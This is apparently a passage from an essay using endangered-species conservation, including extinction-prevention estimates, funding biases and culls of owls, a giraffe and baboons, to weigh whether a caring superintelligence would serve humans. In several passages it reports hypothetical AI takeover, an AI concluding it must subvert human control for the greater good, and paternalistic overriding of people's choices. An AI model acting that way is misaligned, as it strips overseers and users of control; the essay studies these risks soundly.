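# Does a powerful agent's care serve a weaker one? Evidence from endangered species and its bearing on AI

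## What it means for care to serve someone

People have long asked whether the care of parents, doctors and governments is good for the weaker people who receive it. The same question now applies to artificial intelligence (AI), because several companies are trying to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything. Many researchers doubt that people could control such a system by force, but some people hope it would treat humans well anyway because it cared about them.

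This hope usually rests on one of two comparisons. Some people expect AI to preserve humans much as conservationists preserve rare species. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe and reject this idea in *Won’t AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Others compare AI to a mother and humans to her baby. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton wants companies to give AI "maternal instincts", according to Rogelberg (2025) in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*.

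The comparison with conservation is useful because people can check it. Humans already have the kind of power over most other animals that a superintelligence might one day have over humans. For decades, some people have used that power to keep endangered species alive, and biologists have recorded what happened to the animals. In this report, the "stronger party" is the agent that makes the decisions, and the "weaker party" is the one whose life those decisions are about. Humans are the stronger party relative to a rhinoceros and would be the weaker party relative to a superintelligence.

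### Care, welfare, autonomy and paternalism

Suppose an 80-year-old man lives alone in a third-floor flat, has fallen twice on the stairs, and wants to stay where he is. His daughter thinks he would be better off in a care home.

To care for someone is to want things to go well for them, for their own sake, and to act on that. A daughter who wants her elderly father safe only so that she can stop worrying does not yet care for him in this sense. The philosopher Stephen Darwall (2002) argues in *Welfare and Rational Care* that a person can even want someone's good as an end in itself, out of habit or whim, and still have no concern for them. If the father fell, someone who merely wanted him to do well would be disappointed or frustrated, whereas a daughter who cared for him would be sad on his behalf.

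Welfare is how well a life goes for the one living it. Philosophers commonly sort theories of welfare into the three families that appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry:

- On pleasure accounts, the father's life goes well to the extent that enjoyment outweighs suffering in it.
- On desire accounts, it goes well to the extent that he gets what he wants.
- On objective-list accounts, certain things, such as friendship and knowledge, make his life better whether or not he enjoys or wants them.

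These accounts can give different answers about whether he is better off staying in the flat. If the home is warm and sociable and he would be more cheerful there, a pleasure account favours moving. A desire account favours staying, because that is what he most wants. An objective list might include both company, which favours the home, and running his own life, which favours the flat.

Welfare also differs from what a person values. Darwall argues that if the two were the same, nobody could knowingly sacrifice himself for something he valued, since getting it would always count as a benefit to him. The father may want to stay because he promised his late wife he would, while knowing that staying is bad for him. Darwall proposes that a person's welfare is whatever it would be rational to want for him insofar as one cares about him. One objection is that this is circular, because care seems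 to be just concern for someone's welfare. Darwall replies that care needs no definition, since psychologists can identify sympathetic concern as a real mechanism in normal human beings. That reply may work for a daughter's care, but it gives no assurance about an AI's, since an AI may or may not have anything like the mechanism.

Sincere care also does not determine what the person who cares should aim for. Darwall imagines a novelist who happily believes that his book has sold 10,000 copies when it has sold 12. Two friends could both care about him, agree on every other fact, and still disagree about whether the pleasant illusion is good for him.

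Autonomy means directing one's life by one's own choices. The father exercises it when he decides where to live, even if he decides badly. For animals, the word has to mean only control over what they do and where they go.

Paternalism is overriding or bypassing someone's choice for that person's own good. Suppose that while the father is in hospital after a third fall, his daughter gives up the lease and sends his furniture to the care home. She meets all three conditions that Gerald Dworkin proposes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* entry. She interferes with his liberty or autonomy. She acts without his consent, which Dworkin notes doesn't require that he object, since he may not know what is happening. And she acts only because she believes it will improve his welfare or otherwise promote his good. Dworkin wonders whether "only" is too strong. If the daughter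 were also tired of driving across town every weekend, most people would still call what she did paternalistic.

None of the three families of theory implies that she may impose what is good for someone. Even if certain things are good for people whatever they want, it doesn't follow that anyone may impose them.

### Three versions of the endorsement test

The obvious way to find out whether care has served someone is to ask him. Endorsement is the weaker party's approval of an outcome. It comes in three versions. The daughter can ask her father before the move whether he accepts it, ask him again a year later, or try to work out what he would accept if he knew everything relevant.

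His answer before the move is the easiest to obtain, but it may rest on ignorance. Dworkin retells John Stuart Mill's case of a man about to walk onto a damaged bridge, whom a bystander cannot warn because they share no language. The man is choosing to cross, but presumably he would choose otherwise if he knew about the damage. Under soft paternalism, the bystander may hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows. If he knows and still wants to cross, the bystander must let him.

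The three versions can conflict in a single case. The father says no before the move, but a year later he says he is glad he came. Suppose that during that year he has also stopped cooking, lost touch with his neighbours and stopped missing them. If someone had described all this to him beforehand, he might well have refused, since a person can reject a life he knows he would come to like.

The recipient's later approval is partly a product of the care. Two cases from the philosophy of well-being show how this happens. Derek Parfit imagined a drug, free and in endless supply, that gives no pleasure but produces a very strong craving every morning and severe suffering if the craving goes unmet. If well-being were just the sum of satisfied desires, the addict would be doing well. By the same reasoning, a stronger party could create a need, meet it every day, and receive daily approval for doing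 so. In the other case, an upbringing shapes approval without creating a craving. An orphan who has trained as a monk since earliest childhood is offered work outside the monastery as a cook or a gardener, but he chooses to remain a monk because his upbringing has left him with no conception of the alternatives.

Informed endorsement is meant to deal with the case of the monk, and it already has a use in AI. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses to try to shape the values of its Claude models, accepts forms of reliance on the AI that a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it. But if he has said that he wants to improve his own skills, he might not endorse being handed the finished code.

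Nobody can observe informed endorsement, so the stronger party has to estimate it, and the estimate is only as good as that party's knowledge and honesty. Informed endorsement also raises a problem for anyone who thinks welfare consists in getting what one wants. If the father would want the care home were he fully informed, but does not want it now, moving him there satisfies none of his desires. A daughter who moves him because he would hypothetically approve is relying on an objective list of things that are good for people whether or not they want them. Even a fully informed desire may not show what is good for someone. John Rawls described a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Philosophers disagree about whether this would be the best life for her.

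Mill proposed ranking pleasures by consulting people who had experienced both kinds. The daughter could likewise talk to people who had lived in a care home and then moved out. Her father's approval after a year is also better evidence if he could leave and still has somewhere to go back to. The case that care has served him is strong when all three versions agree, and weakest when it rests on later approval alone.

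### Applying the test to animals

Animals have no opinions about breeding programmes, and welfare may not even be the same thing for them as for people. Most philosophers favour a single account of welfare for every creature whose life can go well or badly, but some, including Christine Korsgaard, argue for separate accounts for humans and other animals. In practice, people who manage animals rely on proxies, which are observable things that should accompany a good life.

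Survival is the simplest sign of welfare to record, but an animal can live for a long time in pain or fear. Health is a better sign, since illness and injury usually hurt, but a vet who finds sound teeth and a good weight has learned little about boredom or frustration. Reproduction is what a conservationist most needs to see, but it is a poor sign of welfare because natural selection favours animals that breed, whether or not they enjoy their lives. Hens keep laying in cramped cages, and well-fed cheetahs in zoos have often failed to produce cubs.

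Choice tests are the closest we can come to asking an animal what it wants. Researchers offer it two kinds of bedding or food, or measure how hard it will push a weighted door to reach one of them. But the animal can choose only among the options people have thought to provide, and it chooses what attracts it now, as when a dog eats chocolate that poisons it. An animal reared in a cage may also avoid open ground because it has never known anything else.

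These proxies match some parts of the endorsement test better than others. An animal's choice between two pens resembles present approval. An animal that keeps returning to a feeding station it is free to leave shows something like later approval, though it may return because it has lost the habit of finding food elsewhere. No proxy corresponds to informed approval, so a human has to judge that on the animal's behalf.

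Conservationists make such judgements constantly. A species recovery programme aims to bring a threatened population back to a size at which it is unlikely to die out. When few animals remain, staff may catch some or all of them, breed them in captivity without pairing close relatives, and release the young. They also move animals to found new populations or to bring new genes into inbred ones. They put out food where the habitat supplies too little, and they trap, poison or fence out predators. Catching a wild bird interferes with its autonomy in the thin sense, and the bird has not consented. Whether this is paternalism towards the bird depends on whether the catchers are acting for its good or for the good of its species.

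### AI that cares and AI that follows instructions

AI alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intended. This is difficult partly because an instruction rarely contains the whole aim. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reports Hinton's example of someone telling an AI to reduce the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system would conclude that the best method was to get rid of people, while a really smart one would realise that the person wanted a better world for people to live in. But a system can understand what people meant without wanting it, and developers cannot yet be sure of instilling the wants they intend. Askell and colleagues accept that imperfect training could leave a model with harmful values or mistaken views.

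Developers also have to decide what the aim should be. An AI aligned to follow instructions does what it is told, within limits, by the people entitled to direct it. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, its account of the rules it sets for its models, OpenAI describes benefiting humanity as its own goal, not one that models should pursue autonomously. It says they should follow a chain of command that includes those rules and the instructions of OpenAI, developers and users. The company's reason is respect for human autonomy, since training models to obey or refuse according to its own view of what is good for society would mean deciding moral questions on a very broad scale.

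An AI aligned to care has human welfare as its own goal. If the father told an instruction-following assistant to cancel his place at the care home, it would do so, but an assistant aligned to care would have a reason to hesitate.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 for building an AI "robustly aligned to care about sentient life". He thought this might be easier to build than an AI that cared for humans alone, because the AI would itself be sentient. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that most sentient beings would then be AIs, so humans would be a very small fraction of those cared for. Sutskever granted that the criterion might not be the best one. He also warned that if a sufficiently powerful system single-mindedly pursued even a sensible aim such as this one, people "might not like the results".

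Anthropic's approach combines care with deference. Askell and colleagues want Claude's help to come from real care for people's long-term flourishing, without paternalism. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude thinks is wrong, Claude may object but should then try to fix it as the user wishes. Askell and colleagues also rank not undermining human oversight above care, even where Claude is confident in its own reasoning. A commenter on *Claude's new constitution*, a LessWrong post, reports that some people still prefer OpenAI's approach, since an AI with long-term goals could more easily conclude that it had to subvert human control for the greater good. Hinton has a similar worry about benevolence. Ma quotes him as saying that AI might be safer if our well-being were its main concern, which it currently is not, but also that an AI so much smarter than people would often take control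 from them simply to get things done.

The conservation record is mainly relevant to AI aligned to care. Animals don't give conservationists instructions, so the outcome depends on how much the humans care and how good their judgment is.

Such care can fail in several separate ways. The stronger party may care too little to make the sacrifices that helping requires, or may care about something other than the individual in its care, such as a species. It may not know what the weaker party needs or wants. Its help may do harm at once, or may work for years but leave the weaker party dependent on it. Even successful help may take away more freedom than it is worth. Care can also fail because nobody is able to correct the stronger party when it is wrong. The daughter could fail in nearly all of these ways while still loving her father. More care would help him if she cares too little, but if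 she is mistaken about what is good for him, it may only make her press harder. If nobody can overrule her, he has no remedy in either case.

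## How many species human concern has saved, and which it passes over

People have kept dozens of bird and mammal species from dying out since the early 1990s. The Mauritius kestrel, a small falcon that lives in the forests of one island in the Indian Ocean, was down to four wild birds in 1974. Five years later the environmentalist Norman Myers suggested that people might abandon it to its "all-but inevitable fate" and spend the money on birds with better prospects. Conservationists on Mauritius kept trying to save it. They controlled the introduced mammals that preyed on the island's birds, put out food and nest boxes, and bred kestrels in captivity for release. By the late 1990s there were between 350 and 500 kestrels, but by 2021 the number had fallen below 250 again (Smith, Ewen and colleagues, 2026, *Inevitable fates?*).

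The kestrel's recovery doesn't by itself prove that care saved it, because rare species sometimes recover unaided and help sometimes has no effect. To measure the effect of care, researchers need a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without it.

### Estimating an extinction that did not happen

The ideal test of conservation would take a hundred species close to extinction, help fifty chosen at random and leave the rest alone, but no conservationist would agree to run it. *Evaluating past and future contributions of conservation programs to species recovery*, a 2025 paper, explains that researchers instead use population trends, computer models and expert judgement to estimate what would have happened without help.

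Most of this work relies on the Red List, in which the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) sorts species by their risk of extinction. The categories, from lowest risk to highest, are least concern, near threatened, vulnerable, endangered, critically endangered, extinct in the wild and extinct. A species is extinct in the wild if its only survivors live under human care. Biologists call a species threatened if it is vulnerable, endangered or critically endangered.

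The best-known estimate comes from Bolam, Mair and colleagues (2021), in *How many bird and mammal extinctions has recent conservation action prevented?* They wanted to know how many species would have vanished from the wild between 1993 and 2020 if all conservation had stopped in 1993. To find the birds and mammals that conservation could plausibly have saved, they first selected species that had been endangered or worse at some time since 1993, with fewer than 250 mature animals. This left 368 birds and 263 mammals. Limiting the list to species that faced a continuing threat and had received some help cut the numbers to 48 and 25. Specialists on each species then checked the evidence, which reduced the list to 39 birds and 21 mammals.

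Next, 28 people assessed the birds and 26 assessed the mammals. For each species, they read a summary of its numbers, its threats and the help it had received. They then estimated the probability that it would have died out in the wild by 2020 without that help, giving a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best estimate. They did this alone and anonymously, then saw everyone's answers, discussed each species on a conference call and revised their figures in private. Researchers use this procedure, the Delphi method, so that people can learn from one another without giving way to the most confident person.

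Bolam and colleagues took the median best estimate for each species. Fifteen birds had a median of at least 90%, and another 11 had a median above 50%. Six more birds had been extinct in the wild at some point in the period, and these counted as certain because only captive breeding had kept them in existence. Conservation therefore prevented 21 to 32 bird extinctions, depending on whether the cutoff is 90% or 50%. The same method gave 7 to 16 mammals, for a total of 28 to 48 species. Over the same years, 15 bird and mammal species died out or almost certainly did. Without conservation there would have been 43 to 63 extinctions, 2.9 to 4.2 times as many.

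The probabilities are opinions, which is the method's weak point. Everyone who gave them co-wrote the paper, and many worked for conservation organisations, so they had some reason to think well of conservation. But the method also covers only birds and mammals, although another 70 species in other groups exist only under human care, and it ignores species that human help kept from becoming rare.

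"Prevented" has a narrow meaning here too, because the estimate covers only survival to 2020. Of the 32 bird species, 47% were still critically endangered and 16% still had no wild population. The mammals include the vaquita, a Mexican porpoise with only six known survivors in 2018.

A cruder method, which needs no panel of experts, compares two versions of the Red List Index, a measure of how fast species are moving between categories of extinction risk. *Measuring trends in extinction risk*, a 2025 review, describes how researchers applied it to vertebrates between 1980 and 2008. One version used the real record, and the other left out every improvement that conservation had caused. Without those improvements, the vertebrates' decline would have been at least a fifth faster. The method doesn't count species that conservation kept from moving into a worse category, so it must understate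 what conservation did.

### Outcomes with and without help

Myers's advice was about species that had almost died out, and Smith and colleagues have studied how such species fare in general. They found 147 bird and mammal species that had numbered fewer than 50 in the wild at some time since 1950, and enough time had passed to judge the outcome for 141 of them. Some had received direct action, such as predator control, nest boxes or captive breeding. The others had received nothing, or only indirect action such as a law or a publicity campaign.

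| | Species | Recovered to at least 100 | Still below 100 | Extinct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct action | 51 | 31 (61%) | 14 (27%) | 6 (12%) |
| No direct action | 90 | 2 (2%) | 55 (61%) | 33 (37%) |

The gap is very large, and it may be larger than the table suggests, since 22 of the 69 species still below 100 may already have disappeared from the wild. Recovery after direct action was slow, taking 18 years or more for half of the species that recovered. Indirect action alone was not associated with recovery. Legal protection may make practical work easier, but it does little for a species without that work.

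Because nobody assigned the help at random, part of the gap could have another cause. In about four-fifths of the cases with known timing, the population fell below 50 after the work had started or shortly before, which is evidence against the possibility that conservationists adopted species that were already recovering. More plausibly, they picked the easier problems. They know how to clear rats from an island, but they have no good remedy for the avian malaria that is killing Hawaii's forest birds. If they did choose easier cases, the same effort spent on the neglected species would save fewer than 61% of them. Some neglected species may also be more common than the Red List suggests, because assessors make cautious estimates when nobody has counted properly. To allow for this, Smith and colleagues randomly removed up to half of the critically endangered species that had received no direct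 action, and direct action was still associated with recovery.

Conservation also usually helps in less desperate cases. *The positive impact of conservation action* (Langhammer, Bull and colleagues, 2024) pooled 186 studies that followed some measure of nature over time, with and without an intervention. A study that tracked several species or measures counted as several trials, for a total of 665. In 45.4% of trials, nature improved and did better than it would have without action. In another 20.6%, it declined, but more slowly than it would have without action. Together, these make up the two-thirds success rate in the paper's abstract.

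In most of the rest, conservation did worse than doing nothing. Nature declined faster under the intervention in 20.6% of trials, and in 11.6% it improved but would have improved more without it. In the United States, for instance, weedkiller used against invasive plants also damaged native wildflowers. Some protected areas had so little money and enforcement that poaching or farming grew faster inside them than outside. The pooled studies also have gaps. Half took place in western Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand, and only five examined captive breeding and release, one of the most common methods for saving the rarest animals.

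The benefit depended heavily on the type of conservation work. Langhammer and colleagues expressed it in standard deviations so that they could compare studies that measured different things. Removing or controlling invasive species had an average effect of about 7, while protected areas had an effect of about 1.4.

These efforts have slowed the loss of species but have not stopped it. *Past conservation efforts reveal which actions lead to positive outcomes for species* (Simkins, Sutherland and colleagues, 2025) compares the Red List's first and latest assessments of amphibians, birds and mammals since 1980. It finds that 201 species moved to a lower-risk category and 1,220 to a higher-risk one. Twenty-five went from least concern to critically endangered, and none did the reverse. Nearly all the species that improved had some conservation action in place. Assessors credited conservation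 for 71% of the improvements in birds and mammals, and other causes for 5.5%. *A global indicator of species recovery* (2025) reports a similar pattern for a sample of species scored by how close they were to full recovery. Their average score fell from 64% in 1950 to 45% in 2020, and would have been about 30% without conservation.

### Which species attract the money

People do not choose which animals to help by how endangered the animals are. *Limited and biased global conservation funding means most threatened species remain unsupported* (Guenard, Hughes and colleagues, 2025) examined about 14,600 conservation projects over 25 years. Only about 6% of threatened species received any of the money, while 29% of it went to species classed as "least concern".

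Vertebrates received 82.9% of the conservation funding, according to Down To Earth's *Wildlife conservation funds biased against smaller species*. Plants and invertebrates received 6.6% each. Amphibians, which are among the most threatened groups, received 2.8%, and their funding has been falling. The University of Hong Kong's *Who Gets the Lion's Share?* (2025) reports that 87% of the money for reptiles went to the seven species of marine turtle, although more than a thousand species of lizards and snakes are threatened.

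Benoit Guénard, who led the study, blames the "charisma" of the favoured species. *The bias in saving nature* (2025) gives much the same explanation, that large, furry animals inspire empathy and bring in donors. People also like turtles, though they are not furry. Scientists have similar tastes. Caldwell, Hobbs and Laruson (2024), in *Global trends and biases in biodiversity conservation research*, reviewed thousands of papers from four decades and found that some of the most-studied species were at low risk and some were domestic animals.

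Part of this has more innocent explanations. A species of least concern might owe its safety to the money spent on it. But that can't explain much, because only 34 amphibians, birds and mammals have moved up to least concern since 1980 in the assessments that Simkins and colleagues compared. Protecting elephants may also cost more than protecting frogs, and a reserve for elephants shelters the other species that live there. The funding study counted projects aimed at particular species and paid for by large funders, so it missed many local efforts and much of the work on whole habitats. Some of the 94% of threatened species it counted as unsupported will have received help in those ways.

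Other counts of neglected species have a similar weakness. Simkins and colleagues found no reported action for 41% of threatened animal species in the groups they studied, including 1,324 that were critically endangered. *Global shortfalls in documented actions to conserve biodiversity* (2024) puts the share of threatened land species with insufficient or no help at 58%, but that figure may include species whose help nobody has recorded. Even the recorded help is often slight. The most common entry by far means only that a species' mapped range overlaps a protected area.

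The exact number of neglected species is uncertain, but the direction of the bias is clear. A scientist commenting on the study for the Science Media Centre pointed out that human activity harms every kind of organism without much distinction, but efforts to undo the harm follow people's preferences. For example, if a frog and a panda lose the same forest, only the panda is likely to have a conservation fund dedicated to it.

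### Concern against other aims

The sums are also small. The projects that Guenard and colleagues examined received US$1.93 billion over 25 years, or about $77 million a year. That is 0.3% of NASA's annual budget and 0.01% of the US military's, according to the University of Hong Kong. Conservation as a whole receives at least $121 billion a year, by an estimate that Langhammer and colleagues cite, but little of that goes to particular endangered species. In August 2026 two American organisations, Re:wild and the Bezos Earth Fund, pledged $200 million for 100 species that were critically endangered or extinct in the wild, according to Mongabay's *100 species on the brink get a $200m conservation lifeline* (2026). The pledge amounts to $2 million per species, and its total is more than the earlier projects received in two and a half years, on average.

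Conservation therefore lacks money mostly because people choose to spend it on other things. In *Conservation resource allocation, small population resiliency, and the fallacy of conservation triage*, Wiedenfeld and colleagues (2021) argue that the world has more than enough wealth to meet the needs of threatened species and lacks only the will to spend it. They add that small grants to local groups might meet those needs for much less than people suppose.

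The US Endangered Species Act of 1973 is, on paper, among the strongest commitments any government has made to other species, but Congress has let other aims override it. In 1978 the US Supreme Court held that Congress had meant to stop extinctions "whatever the cost", and it blocked a nearly finished dam in Tennessee. The dam's reservoir would have destroyed the only known home of the snail darter, a fish about three inches long. The next year Congress exempted the dam, and the reservoir filled. The fish survived because biologists had moved some to other rivers.

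Open defeats like this one are unusual, and delay is much more common. According to *Evolving conservation*, a 2026 paper, it takes years to decades to get from a petition to list a species to a working recovery plan. Popularity also affects funding under the Act. Federal agencies rank listed species by how urgently they need help, but a study by Bellon, cited in *Biocultural aspects of species extinctions*, found that a species' prominence on the internet affected its funding more than its official rank did.

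The rules can also change with the government. In April 2025 the two agencies that administer the Act proposed to withdraw their definition of "harm", under which it can be illegal to damage an animal's habitat so badly that the animal dies or is injured. In November 2025 they proposed to let officials state the economic costs of listing a species alongside the decision to list it.

People rarely choose to let a species go extinct. Smith and colleagues looked for species that went extinct after conservationists deliberately gave up on them, and found much explicit evidence for only one, the Yangtze river dolphin. The Christmas Island pipistrelle, a small Australian bat, is more typical. Conservationists knew for over a decade that it was in danger, and it went extinct while people were still deciding what to do.

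### Whether slight care from an AI would be enough

Humans as a whole care about other species a little, and that little has been enough to save some of them. Whether slight care from a superintelligence would save humans is a matter of dispute among people who study AI risk. In 2023 Soares published a post called *But why would the AI kill us?*, about why an AI with no particular hatred of people might still destroy them. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied in the comments that even slight care could be enough to spare humanity. His argument has three premises:

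1. Sparing humanity would cost a superintelligence almost nothing. If it could use the resources of the solar system and beyond, Earth would be a tiny part of what it had. Earth receives less than a billionth of the sun's light.
2. A superintelligence might well care about people to some slight degree, even if most of what it wanted had nothing to do with them.
3. An agent that cares about something even slightly will protect it when doing so costs less than the thing is worth to it.

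If all three hold, humanity would probably survive even under an AI that kept nearly everything else for itself.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer this hope in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page on their book's website. They dispute only the second premise. Christiano's argument requires an AI that has the right goal but gives it very little weight. They think an AI is much more likely to have a goal that resembles care for humans but differs from it in some important way. As an example, they imagine a superintelligence with every human value except a liking for novelty, which might make everyone live the same excellent day over and over. They consider this case unrealistic, since engineers skilled enough to get that close could probably get the rest right, but it shows why nearly right values do not guarantee a nearly right outcome.

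Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that an AI would pick up slight care at all. They suspect that people's tendency to absorb minor concerns from their surroundings is a human quirk, perhaps a product of peer pressure and our tribal ancestry. If an AI did acquire such a concern early on, they mostly expect the concern to disappear once the AI began to reflect on its goals and modify itself.

They then suppose, for the sake of argument, that an AI spends a millionth or a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want". Two problems remain. The first is that an agent also acts on its other preferences. People who want to preserve nature also dislike suffering, so if they had the power, many would rid nature of the mosquitoes that kill children and the parasites that eat their hosts alive. An AI that wanted to preserve humans would likewise have other preferences, and might alter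 people to suit them.

The other problem is that the phrase can mean many things. The AI might grant every wish, including someone's wish for humanity to end. It might hold people forever to the moral views of the 2020s. It might decide that nearly all living things count as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals on Earth. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as examples, not predictions. They call the right kind of care a "small, narrow target". They accept that people might one day learn to hit it, perhaps by building an AI that wants to do what humans mean rather than one with a list of human values, but they don't think companies will manage it while racing one another with current methods.

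The two sides are partly arguing about different outcomes. Christiano concludes that people would survive, while most of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples are worlds in which people survive but live badly. Bolam and colleagues counted a bird species as saved even if it survived only in captivity, and by that standard a small human population in an enclosure would also count as saved. Yudkowsky and Soares would call that a tragedy on a cosmic scale. But they also disagree with Christiano about survival, since they think even an enclosure of happy humans is unlikely.

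The conservation record gives Christiano some support on survival. Care kept species alive without being very precise. The people who paid to save turtles and kestrels had mixed motives and a poor understanding of what it is like to be either animal, and they spent a tiny share of human wealth. However, they already cared about the animals to some extent. The record shows what slight care can do once it exists, but not how likely a training process is to produce it.

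Species can go without help even when helping them would be cheap. Helping a thousand threatened species of lizards and snakes would cost very little next to a military budget, yet most receive nothing because hardly anyone thinks about them. An AI would find humans hard to overlook, since it would have learned from an enormous amount of human writing, but it could know about people without caring about them. Human tastes are also a poor guide to an AI's. People favour large mammals partly because these animals arouse their empathy, and an AI may have no comparable response to people.

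Christiano's first premise depends on what else the AI wants. Human care has worked best where it conflicted with nobody's interests. Almost two-thirds of the birds that Bolam and colleagues counted as saved live or lived on islands, and their most common threat was invasive species. Few people object to killing rats on a remote island. Hunting and habitat loss are different because somebody wants the meat or the land, and Simkins and colleagues found that species facing those threats were more likely to be declining. If an AI had no special use for Earth, leaving it alone would likewise conflict with little else the AI wanted. If it wanted Earth's surface and energy immediately, perhaps because they were the nearest available while it was still expanding, people would be in the position of animals living on good farmland. Sparing people would then mean giving up most of what the AI had at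 that moment, even though that might be only a tiny share of what it would eventually own.

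## Whether the care is for the species or for its members

Conservationists judge a recovery programme by the size of the population, so a programme can succeed even if it causes many of the animals to suffer or die.

Conservationists chose this focus on populations deliberately. *Individuals Matter*, a paper on ethics in zoos, connects it with the influential Americans Aldo Leopold and Michael Soulé. Leopold wrote in 1949 that an action is right when it tends to preserve the "integrity, stability, and beauty" of the living community. Soulé, a founder of conservation biology, wrote in 1985 that the diversity of life has value in itself. *Clarifying ethical stances in conservation* (Latombe, Arbieu and colleagues, 2025) calls this outlook ecocentrism and contrasts it with sentientism, the view that individual conscious animals are what matters.

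Ecocentrists and sentientists count losses differently. Suppose poisoning a million house mice on an island would save the last few hundred birds of a seabird species. An ecocentrist would weigh a negligible share of the world's house mice against a whole species, while a sentientist would have to weigh a million deaths against a few hundred.

It seems that only individuals can be cared about for their own sake. A species has no feelings or desires, so on most accounts of welfare nothing can go well or badly for it. People can still value a species, as they might value a cathedral, and work hard to preserve it. Its members often benefit from that work, but they can also hinder it.

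### Shooting one owl to save another

The US government plans to shoot many barred owls to save the northern spotted owl. The spotted owl lives in old forests near the Pacific coast, and its numbers have fallen for decades, at first mainly because loggers cut those forests down. Barred owls, which come from eastern North America, spread west during the twentieth century. They are larger and more aggressive, eat a wider range of prey and drive spotted owls out of their territories.

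In August 2024 the US Fish and Wildlife Service approved a strategy that lets trained shooters kill up to about 450,000 barred owls over 30 years in Washington, Oregon and California. They attract the owls with recorded calls and shoot them with shotguns. The agency expects them to kill less than half a percent of North America's barred owls each year.

There is good evidence that the killing would help. In an experiment published in 2021, the biologist David Wiens and colleagues removed barred owls from some forests and left comparable forests alone. The number of spotted owls fell by about 0.2% a year where they removed barred owls and by about 12% a year where they didn't.

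Animal-welfare groups sued to stop the plan. Some members of Congress also opposed it, but in October 2025 the Senate voted 72 to 25 against a resolution that would have cancelled it.

An ecocentrist can easily defend the plan to shoot up to 450,000 barred owls, since barred owls would remain common and spotted owls might otherwise disappear. Counting individual lives weighs against the plan, because it would kill far more barred owls than there are spotted owls. Nothing suggests that a barred owl enjoys its life less than a spotted owl does. The shooters kill it because it belongs to a common species and lives where a rare one needs the space.

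### Why zoos kill healthy animals

The barred owls are at least a different species from the one the government is trying to save, but zoos sometimes kill healthy members of the species they are preserving.

In February 2014 Copenhagen Zoo killed Marius, a healthy young giraffe, dissected him in front of visitors and fed him to its lions. He belonged to a breeding programme run by the European Association of Zoos and Aquaria (EAZA), which tries to keep as much genetic variety as it can in a limited number of enclosures. BBC News' *Why did Copenhagen Zoo kill its giraffe?* reports the association's explanation that Marius was not particularly inbred, but his genes added nothing to the programme because his parents had already produced other young. He also couldn't stay with his family, because zoos usually keep one adult bull with a group of females and move young males out at 18 to 24 months,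 before they start fighting.

At least two other zoos and a private buyer had offered to take Marius. One of the zoos, Yorkshire Wildlife Park, belonged to the same association as Copenhagen and already had his older brother. Bengt Holst, Copenhagen's scientific director, thought that a "genetically more valuable giraffe" should have the place there. The programme's coordinator worried that a zoo outside the association might sell Marius or his offspring to a circus or a private collection. That worry explains why Copenhagen refused some of the offers, but not why it refused Yorkshire's.

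Holst saw the need to kill surplus giraffes as a sign that the breeding programme was succeeding, according to National Geographic (2014). Marius's kind of giraffe did not count as endangered at the time, as The Irish Times' *Anger over Danish zoo’s decision to put down giraffe* points out. The IUCN listed it as endangered in 2018, which strengthens the case for having a healthy zoo population but doesn't show that killing Marius was necessary to maintain one.

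Nuremberg Zoo keeps Guinea baboons, a West African species whose wild population may have fallen by a fifth in 30 years. By July 2025 it had 43 of them in an enclosure meant for 25 adults and their young. On 29 July its staff shot three males and nine females in transport crates, leaving 26 adults and five young animals. They gave tissue samples to researchers and fed the meat to the zoo's predators.

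Nuremberg Zoo's *Baboon Population Management* lists the alternatives that the zoo had considered:

- **Other zoos and sanctuaries.** Only two zoos had taken any of the baboons since 2011, 16 animals in all. The zoo judged later offers unsuitable or could not get basic information about the accommodation. It says that a Welsh sanctuary never answered its questions about space and group size.
- **Release into the wild.** Nobody is running or planning a project to release Guinea baboons, because the zoo and its partners know of no safe habitat for them.
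- **Contraception.** Drugs that should have worked temporarily left females permanently infertile, and the zoo stopped using them in 2018.
- **A bigger enclosure.** The zoo had already enlarged it in 2009 and argued that doing so again would only postpone the problem.

The zoo also had the baboons' welfare in mind. Crowding had led to more fights and bite wounds, and the zoo reports that the remaining animals became calmer after the cull. It considers mating and raising young an important part of a baboon's life, so it saw contraception as a loss for the animals as well as for the breeding programme. Several zoo scientists, including Nuremberg's director, Dag Encke, make this argument in a policy paper described in the University of Zurich's *Rethinking Population Management in Zoos*. They recommend letting zoo animals breed and killing the surplus, partly because contraception leaves zoos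 with ageing populations that may be unable to sustain themselves.

But the welfare argument explains only part of the policy. If the zoo had sterilised its baboons early enough, they could have lived out their lives without overcrowding, although they would have missed raising young. The zoo says permanent sterilisation makes sense only if a population is meant to die out, and it wants this one to continue as a reserve for a possible return to the wild. It chose which animals to kill partly to give the remaining group the age structure and sex ratio it needed. Nuremberg Zoo (2025) describes a conflict between its legal duty to protect species, which requires breeding for decades in limited space, and its duty to look after the animals it has.

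German law forbids killing a vertebrate without "reasonable cause", and no court has decided whether a shortage of space qualifies. A year after the cull, prosecutors had received nearly 800 criminal complaints and were still investigating, according to Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Hunderte Anzeigen* (2026).

In a policy statement, EAZA (2023) defends the general principle that conservation goals may sometimes "take precedence over the right to life of specific individual animals". It adds that in modern welfare science, lack of life counts as neutral. But a neutral state is worse than a good one, so even a painless death deprived Marius of something if he would have enjoyed another 20 years in Yorkshire. A defender could reply that a giraffe makes no plans for those years, so death frustrates no wish to live them. Even if that is right about giraffes, the reply does not extend to people, who do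 make such plans.

### Compassionate conservation and its critics

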